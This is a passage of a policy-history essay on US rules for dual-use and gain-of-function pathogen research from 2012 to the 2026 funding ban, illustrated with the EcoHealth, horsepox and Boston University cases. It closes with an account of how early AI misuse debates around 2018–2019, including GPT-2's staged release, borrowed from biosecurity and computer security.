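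Researchers also have an interest in finding that their own work needs no further review. The Institute for Progress wanted institutions, not lead researchers, to identify DURC and enhanced pandemic pathogens. It argued that definitions differed between institutions and that laboratories often did not follow the method they had proposed for identifying such work, but it gave no figures. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) cites a study by Basbug and colleagues, which found that high-status lead researchers often resisted safety requirements, making compliance uneven. That study concerned safety rules in general, so it suggests a risk for DURC review but does not measure it.

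The institution's committee and the funding agency could both question a researcher's DURC assessment, and NIAID used a committee as well as a program officer for P3CO referrals. These checks should catch many biased judgments about projects that someone has flagged. They are less useful when a researcher fails to notice an effect and no one else looks closely.

### A result that came to light late

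EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, used NIH money to study bat coronaviruses and passed some of it to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In January 2023 the HHS Office of Inspector General published an audit of its grants, *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*. According to TheBlaze's article on the audit, *HHS inspector general issues damning report*, NIH had not sent the research to the P3CO panel because it had decided that the work did not involve an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen and was unlikely to produce one.

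NIH had nevertheless raised concerns with EcoHealth about the work. Bloomberg Law's *NIH Negligent in Canceled Wuhan Coronavirus Grant, Watchdog Says* (2023) reported that the project's fifth annual progress report was then late and that NIH did not follow up until nearly two years after it was due. When NIH staff reviewed the report, they concluded that the research had produced a virus with enhanced growth and that EcoHealth should have told them immediately, according to audit findings quoted in the Daily Wire's *Federal Watchdog Slams Fauci's Agency And EcoHealth Over Deal With Wuhan Lab*. EcoHealth replied that NIH had never asked for the late report.

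Enhanced growth does not establish that a virus is more transmissible or virulent in people, so the audit did not prove that NIH had been wrong about the P3CO definition. The clearer failure was in monitoring. A review before funding depends on a forecast, so officials need to learn quickly if the forecast is wrong. In this case they did not, and EcoHealth also failed to get the laboratory data it requested from Wuhan.

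The DURC policies were better designed to handle unexpected results, but they did not cover coronaviruses. ASPR officials told GAO that they might require agencies to notify them of unexpected results from research the panel had approved. Such a requirement could help only with projects that had already gone to the panel.

The mousepox experiment had shown two decades earlier that reviewers cannot foresee every result. A defender of the P3CO trigger could therefore argue that EcoHealth's case called for stricter reporting, not a different definition. But officials are less likely to monitor a project closely once they have decided it falls outside the rules. NIH's monitoring of EcoHealth's project failed even though the agency had recognized a possible danger.

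### Horsepox and the Boston University coronavirus

In January 2018 a team at the University of Alberta published a paper reporting that it had made live horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Tonix, an American drug company that hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, paid for the work. Horsepox is not a known threat to people, and it may no longer exist in nature. But it is closely related to smallpox, and critics feared the paper would help someone recreate the smallpox virus.

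The other case concerns the virus that causes COVID-19. In October 2022 researchers at Boston University reported that they had made a hybrid of the Omicron variant and an early strain. The hybrid killed 80 percent of the mice infected with it, while the early strain killed all the mice infected with it and Omicron killed none. The researchers used mice that are unusually vulnerable to the virus, so these figures are not estimates of the danger to people.

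| Rule | Horsepox | Boston University hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DURC policies | Did not apply. Horsepox was not on the agent list, and the work took place in Canada without US federal money. | Did not apply. No coronavirus was on the list. |
| P3CO framework | Did not apply. HHS did not fund the work, and horsepox was not a likely pandemic threat. | Open to dispute, because of how the university paid for the experiments and which strain reviewers used for comparison. |
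| US select agent rules | Did not apply. Horsepox was not a select agent, and the laboratory was in Canada. | Did not cover this hybrid. In November 2021 HHS had listed hybrids that added virulence factors from the original SARS virus, but this one combined two strains of SARS-CoV-2. |
| What happened | The publisher's committee on dual-use research approved the paper. | The university's biosafety committee and Boston's health commission had approved the work. NIH began to examine whether it should have reviewed it, but the P3CO panel never did. |

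The horsepox case shows a weakness in any rule that starts with the organism in the laboratory. The Alberta team's work closely matched the 2012 policy's category for extinct agents, but the category included only listed agents, and horsepox was not listed. The same project at a federally funded American university would therefore have needed no DURC review. The NSABB's broader 2007 version of the category would have covered the work.

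Review would at least have made a committee consider the horsepox work before the virus existed, instead of when the team was ready to publish. It might not have changed much else. The team's defenders could argue that the poliovirus work of 2002 had already made the principle public and that a better vaccine was worth having. A committee might have accepted these arguments and asked only for some details to be left out.

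The Boston University case raises a different problem. SARS-CoV-2 was plainly capable of causing a pandemic, so reviewers would have had to decide whether the researchers had enhanced it. The hybrid was deadlier in mice than Omicron but less deadly than the early strain. The university compared it with the early strain and said the research had not produced a more dangerous virus. The framework does not specify which parent strain reviewers should use as the baseline. Reviewers who compared one trait at a time could also miss the importance of a hybrid that combined Omicron's ability to evade immunity with some of the early strain's virulence.

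The university also said it had paid for the experiments with its own money and had used NIH money only for tools and methods that it later used in them. NIAID officials said the researchers had not told them about this work. If the university was right about the funding, it had no duty to seek P3CO review, even for a virus that met the definition.

The NSABB addressed several of these gaps in its final report, reposted online as *Rapport original du National Science Advisory Board for Biodefence des Etats Unis* (2023). The government had asked the board in February 2022 to evaluate the DURC and P3CO rules. In March 2023 the board concluded that the P3CO definition was too narrow, because reviewers looking only for pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent might overlook others that could cause a pandemic. It also recommended applying the seven DURC categories to all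 pathogens and toxins that affect people, animals or plants, and ending the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work.

Some critics thought that even a much longer list would miss important dangers. Sam Weiss Evans argued in *When All Research Is Dual Use*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, that new threats were most likely to appear in the fields that received the least security attention. His example was a drug company whose researchers had spent years using AI to predict which molecules were toxic so that they could avoid them. They had not considered searching for toxic molecules until they were invited to a security conference. When they tried it, their system proposed 40,000 probably lethal molecules in under six hours. Evans wanted funders and scientists to look for security problems in all research, though he accepted that lists of known dangers remained essential.

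Wider coverage can hinder the response to a pandemic. HHS officials told GAO that making SARS-CoV-2 a select agent would have burdened hospitals and testing laboratories with registration and inspections while they were responding to COVID-19. The law allowed HHS to waive such requirements in an emergency, but for no more than 60 days. DURC review would not have imposed the same duties on hospitals, but a wide trigger could still have delayed urgent research. The Institute for Progress supported ending the blanket exclusions and proposed a temporary exemption for work on vaccines and treatments against a pathogen already spreading in a declared emergency.

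### Research outside federal funding

A wider list of agents would not have brought the horsepox project under US policy, because the project was done abroad with private funding. GAO concluded in 2023 that even within the United States, HHS had only limited oversight of privately funded work on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens.

Private laboratories still faced some oversight. Select agent regulations applied regardless of who funded the research, and the horsepox paper went through a publisher's dual-use review. A company may also have commercial reasons to avoid an accident or a scandal. But regulations based on named agents would not cover an unlisted virus, and a publisher sees research only after it has been done.

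GAO had long recommended that a single federal body assess the combined risks of high-containment laboratories, including those doing privately funded research on potential pandemic pathogens. As of December 2025, the government had not created one. Private laboratories had no general duty to report such research, so nobody knows how many projects the P3CO framework left out.

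## 2024 to 2026: From a wider review to a ban on funding

In May 2024 the White House merged the DURC and P3CO rules into one policy and widened both, which addressed many of the criticisms from the NSABB and GAO. A year later, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. The replacement, released in July 2026, bars federal funding for much of the research that the earlier policies had only sent for review.

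### The two categories of the 2024 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024) is usually called the DURC/PEPP policy, where PEPP stands for pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. It sorts research into Category 1, which replaces the earlier DURC policies, and Category 2, which replaces the P3CO framework. A project that fits both goes through the stricter Category 2 review.

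Category 1 keeps the old sequence of agent, outcome and risk. The agent list grew the most, from 15 agents and toxins to all select agents, all pathogens in NIH's Risk Group 4 and most of those in Risk Group 3. Pathogens in both groups cause serious or lethal disease, but those in Risk Group 3 may be treatable or preventable, while those in Risk Group 4 usually have no treatment or vaccine. The checklist in the U.S. government's *Implementation Guidance for the United States Government Policy for Oversight* (2024) has about 90 entries, including the viruses that cause SARS, MERS and COVID-19, and several crop diseases. Officials left out a few Risk Group 3 organisms, including HIV and the tuberculosis bacterium.

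Category 1 also covers human pathogens without an assigned risk group that need BSL-3 or BSL-4 containment. The institution determines the containment level for a newly discovered or hybrid virus, so the virus can come under the policy before any official has heard of it. This only partly solves an old problem with lists, since horsepox, for example, is not on the checklist.

The second step is to ask whether the work can be "reasonably anticipated" to have one of nine outcomes:

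1. make a pathogen more transmissible;
2. make a pathogen more virulent, or make a harmless microbe cause disease;
3. make a toxin more toxic, or produce a new one;
4. make an agent more stable in the environment or easier to disseminate;
5. alter its host range or tropism;
6. make it harder to detect with standard tests;
7. make it more resistant to drugs, vaccines or other interventions;
8. help it overcome existing immunity;
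9. make a host population more susceptible to it.

These categories are mostly a rearrangement of those from 2012. Officials split three of the old categories in two, which separated drug resistance from evading detection for the first time since the NSABB combined them in 2007. They moved the category for extinct agents to Category 2. They also dropped the exception for immunity research with a clinical or agricultural justification.

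The last step is the risk test, which classifies research as DURC if someone could misuse its results to pose a significant threat "with no, or only minor, modification". That phrase replaced "directly" in the earlier definition and is a little easier to apply, since a reviewer can ask how much further work an attacker would have to do.

The guidance has an example of research that passes the first two steps and may fail the third, which the 2015 training case lacked. A team plans to study how yellow fever virus could escape vaccine immunity and how it could become resistant to drugs still in development. The virus is on the list and both experiments match an outcome. But yellow fever has no approved drug, so a virus that resists the experimental ones is no harder to treat than the original. The institution's committee may decide that only the vaccine experiment belongs in Category 1.

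### Pandemic pathogens

Category 2 has no agent list. It depends on the idea of a pathogen with pandemic potential, which is likely to be capable of wide and uncontrollable spread among people and would likely cause at least moderate disease. P3CO had required a pathogen to be highly virulent, so the new threshold was lower. A project belongs in Category 2 if it involves such a pathogen or could be expected to create one, and if it could be expected to do one of four things:

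1. enhance transmissibility in people;
2. enhance virulence in people;
3. help the pathogen evade human immunity;
4. generate, use, reconstitute or transfer an extinct pandemic pathogen, or a previously identified PEPP.

Reviewers must then judge that the resulting pathogen may pose a significant threat to public health, national security or the health system's ability to function. Any work with the smallpox or 1918 influenza viruses falls into Category 2, even if nobody plans to enhance them.

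The 2024 guidance suggests some numerical criteria, unlike the P3CO framework. Under the guidance, wide and uncontrollable spread generally means that each infected person infects more than one other. On this basis, the original SARS virus has pandemic potential in its natural form, but Ebola and H5N1 do not, although a modified version of either might. The classification can change as people acquire immunity, so the guidance treats the early strain of SARS-CoV-2 as a pandemic pathogen in the conditions of 2020 but not in those of May 2024.

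Under the guidance, making the Omicron variant more virulent could produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential (PEPP), so reviewers of the Boston University hybrid would have had a reason to compare it with Omicron as well as with the deadlier early strain.

Officials also defined "reasonably anticipated", as GAO had asked. An outcome meets the definition if experts in the field would expect it with "a non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but an outcome that is technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. Reviewers still have to decide for themselves whether a chance of, say, 3 percent is trivial.

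### How each category was to be reviewed

Under the 2024 policy, the investigator flags a project when applying for money. The funding agency first judges the proposal's scientific merit and asks the institution for a full review only if it is considering funding the project. That order avoids the wasted effort that universities had complained about in 2013.

| Stage | Category 1 | Category 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
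| Institution | Its committee confirms the category, weighs risks and benefits, and drafts a mitigation plan. | The same. |
| Federal review | A review group at the funding agency. | A panel at department level, whose members do not report to the head of the body that may fund the work. |
| Who makes the final decision | A senior official at the funding agency. | An official of assistant secretary rank or equivalent, one with statutory authority over funding, or a senior designee. |
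| Progress reports | Every year. | Every six months. |

Experiments in both categories cannot begin until the agency decides that the benefits justify the risks and approves the plan. Agencies should try to finish their review within 90 days of receiving the documents. If a project produces a dangerous result, the investigator must stop and notify both the institution and the agency.

The department's panel applies seven criteria, almost the same as those in P3CO. Officials dropped the requirement that the pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. They also softened P3CO's exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work. Such work is "not typically" in Category 2, but researchers must watch for results that would move it into that category. In an emergency, a department's secretary can exempt all research on a particular agent for 180 days at a time.

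*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* article reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, reported that the rules would send more studies to special review but were narrower than a proposal from the year before. Marc Lipsitch, who had welcomed the 2014 funding pause, gave the policy an A minus in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024) for the *New York Times*. He thought it was much clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed at how little detail the public would get about risky projects. Agencies were to publish a joint annual summary of the kinds of Category 2 experiments they funded, not an account of each one.

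### What biosafety professionals made of it

The people who would have to run this system were less impressed. In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues brought 45 of them to the University of Nevada, Reno, for two days. Most were biosafety officers, committee chairs and compliance managers from universities, medical institutes and federal laboratories, and some were scientists who led their own research. They discussed DURC on the first day and PEPP on the second, in 16 small-group sessions and two large ones. The researchers promised participants anonymity, recorded the discussions, and sorted more than 200,000 words of transcript by theme.

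Participants supported the policy's aims but found the text long, repetitive and hard to follow, even with scientific training. They thought two institutions could read the same definitions and reach different conclusions about the same project. One said that those responsible for the policy "literally don't know how to apply this". The policy mentioned inspections without describing what inspectors would look at, and funding agencies had not explained their own procedures. Participants also objected to new administrative work without new money, and some feared that research would move to places the policy did not cover.

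The organizers invited participants through professional networks, so the workshop cannot show how common these views were. It also took place before anyone had run a project through the new rules, and three months before NIH published its plans, so experience might have resolved some of the confusion. But the participants' job was to interpret such policies, and they already had the government's long implementation guidance, with its checklist and worked examples. If they could not tell what the policy covered, an ordinary laboratory head would probably have found it harder.

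NIH (2025) announced in January that, starting May 6, 2025, it would apply the policy to new applications and to existing grants as their progress reports came due. It promised further details. NIH rescinded the plan on May 7.

### The executive order of May 2025

Institutions had already prepared for the new requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On May 5, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. In it, he accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight and of funding work in China. He gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, and told officials to arrange the suspension of federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until that was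 done.

The order defined this research in two sentences that do not fit together well. The first describes work that makes an infectious agent or toxin more transmissible or better able to cause disease. The second covers activities that could have "significant societal consequences" and that "seek or achieve" any of seven outcomes. Some of these outcomes, such as evading detection, need not make a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, so a scientist whose work only made a bacterium harder to detect could reasonably have wondered whether the definition applied.

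The order's seven outcomes came from the 2012 policy, not the 2024 policy it was meant to replace. The 2024 policy had nine, with drug resistance and detection in separate categories. The order combined those two again, in nearly the same words as in 2012. But it had no agent list, and it lacked the separate DURC test that reviewers had used since 2012 to dismiss minor cases. That left only the phrase about societal consequences to exclude such cases, and the order did not define it.

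Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in *Science*, reports that NIH suspended 40 projects in 2025 because it judged that they involved dangerous gain-of-function research. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so scientists do not usually expect it to cause a dangerous outbreak. Other suspended projects studied the antibodies that people produce against deadly viruses, without using pathogens directly. NIH later paused at least several more projects.

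Tuberculosis research was suspended even though the 2024 policy had deliberately left the bacterium off its list. One likely explanation is that drug resistance, a common subject of tuberculosis research, is among the seven outcomes, and these apply without an agent list that would automatically exclude the bacterium.

NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomed parts of the order in its statement *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, but warned that the order threatened research needed for pandemic preparedness. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, while other experts found its wording vague and too broad.

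OSTP's deadline for the new policy was September 2, 2025, but the policy is dated July 20, 2026, more than ten months later. The suspended projects stayed suspended throughout. The order also called for a strategy within 180 days on research without federal funding. The new policy leaves that issue to a working group and states in a footnote that a complete ban would need new legislation.

### The seven outcomes in 2012 and 2026

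The White House released the new policy on July 28, 2026. It is 12 pages long, less than half the length of its predecessor. The policy covers research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes and that could result in "significant negative societal consequences". The table compares these outcomes with those of 2012.

| 2012 | 2026 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
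| "Enhances the harmful consequences of the agent or toxin" | "enhancing the harmful consequences of the biological agent" | A footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms. |
| Disrupts "immunity or the effectiveness of an immunization", without clinical or agricultural justification | Disrupts "beneficial immunological response or the effectiveness of an immunization" | The exception for justified work is gone. |
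| Confers resistance to "clinically or agriculturally useful" interventions, or helps the agent evade detection | The same, apart from the term "biological agent" | None of substance. |
| Increases "stability, transmissibility, or the ability to disseminate" | "stability, transmissibility, or ability to disseminate" | One "the". |
| Alters "the host range or tropism" | "the host range or tropism" | None. |
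| Enhances the susceptibility of "a host population" | "a human, animal, or plant host population" | Spelled out. The 2025 order had covered only people. |
| Generates or reconstitutes an eradicated or extinct agent on the list of 15 | Any "eradicated or extinct biological agent" | Horsepox could now qualify, if it is extinct. |

Mirror organisms would be microbes built from molecules that are mirror images of those in natural life. Nobody has made one, but in theory they could threaten every living thing. According to Huxiu, no government had yet banned such work by law, and some scientists thought a ban would be premature.

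The wording barely changed, but it now covers a wider range of organisms. "Biological agent" now means any microbe, infectious material or toxin that can harm a person, animal, plant or other living thing, or can spoil food, water or equipment. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), an update for members of a federation of biology societies, describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on consequences. In 2013, one commenter proposed dropping the list, but officials rejected the idea because of the workload.

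The phrase "significant negative societal consequences" excludes trivial cases, so a more stable strain of baker's yeast should easily fall outside the policy. The U.S. Government defines the phrase as an event with substantially negative effects on at least one critical area, such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm commodity. The effect can also come from information, so the test covers the misuse of published methods as well as accidents.

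The test is less helpful for many real pathogens because it covers any research that "could" have such consequences, with no minimum probability. A pessimistic enough reviewer could imagine how almost any work on a serious disease might end up burdening hospitals. The DURC definition at least limited reviewers to consequences they could reasonably anticipate.

### Banned research and research that needs review

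The policy sorts research on biological agents into two groups. Dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research gets no federal money. "Potential DGOF" research could lead to one of the same outcomes and the same kind of consequences. An agency may fund it only after a new independent review body has made a recommendation.

How a project is treated therefore depends on whether it poses a "substantial risk" of an outcome or only has the potential for it. The policy defines an outcome as potential if experts would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", which repeats the 2024 explanation of "reasonably anticipated" almost word for word. A project with a trivial risk can go ahead freely, one with a non-trivial risk needs review, and one with a substantial risk loses its funding. The policy does not define "substantial risk", so the boundary between the last two categories is unclear.

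A project also meets that part of the definition if the researchers are seeking one of the seven outcomes, however unlikely they are to succeed. Oddly, a careful scientist who says she wants to find out what makes a virus more transmissible could therefore be more likely to meet it than one who proposes a similar experiment for another reason and regards greater transmissibility as an unwelcome possibility.

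It is also unclear how much the benefits of research affect whether it is banned. The policy's opening paragraph describes work that people should not do "in any circumstance", but under a footnote to the definition of DGOF, reviewers should weigh a contribution to medical countermeasures (such as vaccines and drugs) against the potential harm. The policy also states that it does not prohibit developing essential medical products. This could mean that a valuable vaccine study may escape the ban, or that the footnote only helps reviewers judge borderline cases.

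Under the earlier policies, a risk mitigation plan described how researchers could do a dangerous experiment more safely, but now it must describe changes that ensure the experiment does not happen. By the policy's definition, a plan is not a way to allow potential DGOF research, yet the policy's main table allows such research after review. The drafters presumably meant that a project should be redesigned until it no longer qualifies.

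### Attestations, audits and penalties

Before applying for federal money, every life scientist must now state in writing whether the proposed work is DGOF or potential DGOF. If it may be either, the scientist and the institution's review committee do an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency is interested in funding a potential DGOF project, the scientist and committee prepare a full assessment and a mitigation plan for the independent body, which should respond within 90 days. An expedited review for emergencies and urgent national security matters should take no more than 30 days.

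Federal agencies are to set up this body together. Its members will be officials and outside experts in fields from microbiology to law enforcement, and it must publish their names and an annual account of its recommendations. That makes it more open than the P3CO panel, whose members were anonymous. The funding agency still makes the final decision, but to fund a project the new body opposed, it would now have to disregard the advice of an independent group whose members are publicly named.

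The body may also audit a random sample of up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year. P3CO had no such check on projects that agencies did not refer. But the new policy does not require any audits, and NIH alone funds so much biology that a quarter of its negative attestations would be a huge number for one panel to check.

Scientists must keep assessing their work after it begins. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and notify their institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. Under the 2014 policy, institutions had 30 days to report a change. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules may lose current funding and be ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. Grant terms will also make compliance "material" to the government's payments, which makes it easier to sue under the False Claims Act,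 the law against obtaining federal money by deception.

These penalties can apply to a failure "to recognize and report unanticipated DGOF research" as well as to deliberate concealment. Punishing someone for missing a result that nobody expected seems harsh. But NIH learned about EcoHealth's enhanced virus nearly two years late, and a rule that punished only proven concealment might not have prompted an earlier report.

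The policy has limited reach outside federal funding. An institution that receives federal life-science money must check all of its research and report any privately funded DGOF work each year, but the policy does not forbid that work. The 2024 rules would have stopped NIH from funding Category 1 and 2 research in China, Russia, Iran and four other countries. The new policy bars federal funding of any life-science research in countries of concern. The ban does not cover purely computational research unless it involves one of these countries or their institutions. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that a federal group will monitor developments in AI and biology.

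### One coronavirus project under four sets of rules

Suppose scientists at an American university find a new bat coronavirus that does not infect people. They ask NIH for money to alter the virus and find out which changes would let it infect human cells, because this could help health agencies decide which bat viruses to watch. They intend to change the virus's host range, and work of that kind has been on every list of experiments of concern since the Fink report.

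No coronavirus is among the 15 agents covered by the 2012 policy and its 2014 companion, so the review stops at the first question and neither policy applies, even though the team is aiming at a listed effect. The university may still review the project under its own rules.

The 2017 P3CO policy has no agent list, but it would cover the project only if the new virus were reasonably anticipated to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. A virus that infects human cells in a laboratory may not be able to spread through a population. NIH staff would probably decide that the project did not meet the standard, so the panel would not review it. They might decide otherwise if the bat virus were a very close relative of the one that causes SARS.

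Under the 2024 policy, the university works out what containment the experiments need, because the bat virus is too new to have a risk group. If they need BSL-3, which is likely, the virus counts as a Category 1 agent. Altering its host range is one of the nine outcomes, so the committee then decides whether someone could misuse the results with little further work. It must also consider Category 2, because the policy treats a change in host range as greater transmissibility if it helps the virus infect people and spread between them. If the committee thinks that this could well happen and that the virus would cause serious disease, the project goes to the department's panel. Otherwise it probably stays in Category 1. In either case, NIH could fund it with suitable safeguards.

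**2026.** The bat virus is a biological agent if it can harm any living thing, and reviewers would probably assume that it can. The team is seeking the fifth outcome, so it can't avoid the ban by arguing that the experiment is likely to fail. The last criterion is whether the work could have significant negative societal consequences, and after COVID-19, few reviewers would deny that a bat coronavirus with a new ability to infect people could have them. The project is therefore very likely DGOF, which NIH can't fund. The team's best option is to redesign the study, perhaps by using a harmless stand-in for the virus, and persuade the independent body that the new version will not produce the banned result.

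Small changes to the project make a large difference:

| Change to the project | 2012 and 2014 | 2017 | 2024 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The team only tests whether the natural virus infects human cells. | No review. | No review, because the virus is not enhanced. | Probably no federal review. | Probably allowed, with a negative attestation. |
| The team tries to make the MERS virus more transmissible. | No review, because MERS is not listed. | Probably goes to the panel. | Category 2. The official guidance has a very similar example. | Almost certainly banned. |
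| A foundation pays for the original project, and the university has other federal grants. | No review. | Not covered. | NIH encourages a review but does not ask for proof of one. | Allowed, but the university must report it. |

The original project went from no review to a ban in 14 years. Its category, a change in host range, had the same wording in 2012 and 2026, but the policies changed which organisms were covered, how strongly the result had to be expected, and the consequence for research that qualified.

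### Support and criticism

The main argument for a ban is that some experiments are not worth the risk, however carefully scientists do them. The NSABB had accepted this in principle in 2016, though it preferred to judge proposals individually. A second argument is that oversight should be independent. According to Huxiu, NIH Director Jay Bhattacharya wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer be able to grade their own work. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he presented the ban as part of his promise of strong and transparent oversight. HHS's *Trump Administration Releases New Government-Wide Policy to End Dangerous High-Risk Research* (2026) also emphasizes stronger oversight of other risky work.

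The case for independence is the stronger of the two, because agencies had referred so few projects to the P3CO panel and no one knew much about the rest. But it supports an independent panel with the power to audit, which the government could have created without a ban.

Lipsitch has long wanted stricter controls, so his doubts deserve attention. Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, quotes him as saying that the ways officials could implement the policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The policy's text supports his view. An agency that set "substantial risk" at 50 percent would ban very little except projects that openly seek a listed outcome, while one that set it at 2 percent could ban much ordinary microbiology.

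Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon that she thought the policy was "intended to put a chill on all kinds of research" on infectious diseases. She pointed out that scientists do experiments because they don't know the results, so they can't always say in advance whether their work will fall under the ban. The mousepox team had the same difficulty. Under the earlier policies, a wrong forecast usually meant another review, but under the 2026 policy a scientist can lose up to five years of funding for one.

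The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) made a similar complaint. It supported robust oversight but called the line between DGOF and potential DGOF ambiguous, and warned that the ban would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect, prevent and treat illness. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports the same worry among infectious disease and biosafety experts.

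The society represents scientists who could lose funding under the policy, but the 40 suspended projects give its opposition some support. If half of the research that NIH identified as dangerous concerned a slow-spreading, treatable disease, the definition reached well beyond pandemic threats. The 2026 policy might correct this, since it defines societal consequences and creates a panel that could clear such projects. That will depend on guidance that agencies were supposed to write in the following months.

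### The deadlines

| Deadline, counted from July 20, 2026 | What was due |
| --- | --- |
| 90 days: October 18, 2026 | The independent review body. |
| 120 days: November 17, 2026 | Guidance for research institutions, and a list of foreign entities of concern. |
| 180 days: January 16, 2027 | Review committees and training at institutions, and new terms in grants and contracts. |

The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 days in another. Huxiu lists October 26 as the deadline for the review body, counting 90 days from the policy's release rather than from the date printed on it.

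By December 5, 2026, the first two deadlines had passed by either way of counting, and the third was six weeks away. There was no readily available public notice that agencies had set up the review body, named its members or issued the guidance, though they may have done some of this without much publicity.

NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a July 28 notice to grant holders, keeps the suspended projects on hold until both the guidance and the review body are in place. Until then, NIH cannot begin to sort the projects it may fund from those it must end. Some of the scientists running these projects have been waiting since the spring or summer of 2025 to learn whether their work counts as dangerous.

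## 2018 to 2023: How AI developers came to tie safeguards to capabilities

While US health officials were putting the P3CO framework into practice, AI researchers were debating misuse in their own field. At first they mostly argued about publication, as biologists had over the mousepox and bird flu papers. In 2023 they turned to testing models for dangerous abilities, and by the end of that year Anthropic and OpenAI had each published rules that tied safeguards to the test results. Many authors named the fields they were learning from, citing computer security at least as often as biology.

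### Publication and the example of computer security

In February 2017, experts on AI, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss how people might misuse AI. The resulting 26-author report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), sorted the threats into digital, physical and political security, with examples such as automated hacking, drone attacks and targeted propaganda. It did not treat biological weapons as a separate domain.

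"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) called AI a dual-use technology and advised researchers to borrow methods from fields with more experience of dual-use risks, with computer security as the main example. It especially favored red teaming, in which experts attack an organization's own systems to find weaknesses. It also proposed exploring responsible disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker before the public, so that there is time to fix it.

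Biology had a smaller part in the report. Brundage and colleagues thought the debate over publishing gain-of-function research was a model of healthy discussion. They also described risk assessment before publication as the norm in biotechnology, which overstated how common it was. US policy required a plan for communicating results only when a project counted as DURC, though some journals and publishers did their own reviews.

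The report treats cryptography, another dual-use technology, mainly as a warning, because governments had struggled to control it through export rules and AI also runs on ordinary computers and has many legitimate uses. Brundage and colleagues left open whether to govern AI as a whole or to focus on algorithms, hardware, software or data. Later frameworks mostly applied to individual trained models. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the report, were then at OpenAI and later helped found Anthropic.

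*Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns during training. OpenAI worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam, so it withheld the full model, the training data and the training code, and released a much smaller version. In May 2019 it released a medium-sized version and shared two larger ones with selected partners. It released the full model in November.

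Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text out of each version, whether anyone was misusing the smaller one, and how soon others would build something similar. This was a judgment about capability, with model size as a rough guide. But OpenAI had not said in advance which finding would trigger a halt to the staged release.

OpenAI called its approach "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and noted that biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated what to publish. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, traced the phrase to computer security and found that OpenAI's critics had drawn on the same field when they argued that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed access to study them. Two master's students at Brown University built their own version of GPT-2 to show that withholding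 it was futile.

Shevlane and Dafoe doubted that the lessons of computer security would carry over to AI. Publishing a software flaw helps defenders greatly because the company can often fix it within weeks and send the repair to everyone. Publishing a way to make a virus helps defenders much less if, as with HIV, nobody has a vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI would probably gain less security from openness than software did, and they urged AI researchers to learn from several fields.

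In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) compared practices from biosafety, information security and the review boards that protect human research subjects. They suggested that machine learning might use something similar to the graded safety levels in biosafety. For instance, an organization that passed an audit could get access to all research material at a given safety level.

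This was four years before Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, but Ovadya and Whittlestone were concerned with who could see the research, not with when a developer should stop training. They cited the World Health Organization's laboratory manual for biosafety, but none of the US policies on dual-use research. They also warned that they had not checked how well any of these practices worked. They noted that research often advances in small steps, which makes it hard to say where it becomes dangerous, and this difficulty applies to every threshold.

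That October, the same pair came closer to the logic of DURC in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019). They suggested assessing risks at the start of a project, when researchers could still drop or monitor a dangerous line of work. They used human-subjects review boards as their example, though DURC policy would have been an obvious precedent. They also saw why early review would be hard. AI researchers often develop general abilities that people can use for many purposes, whereas a scientist planning a bird flu study can usually name the effect she is looking for.

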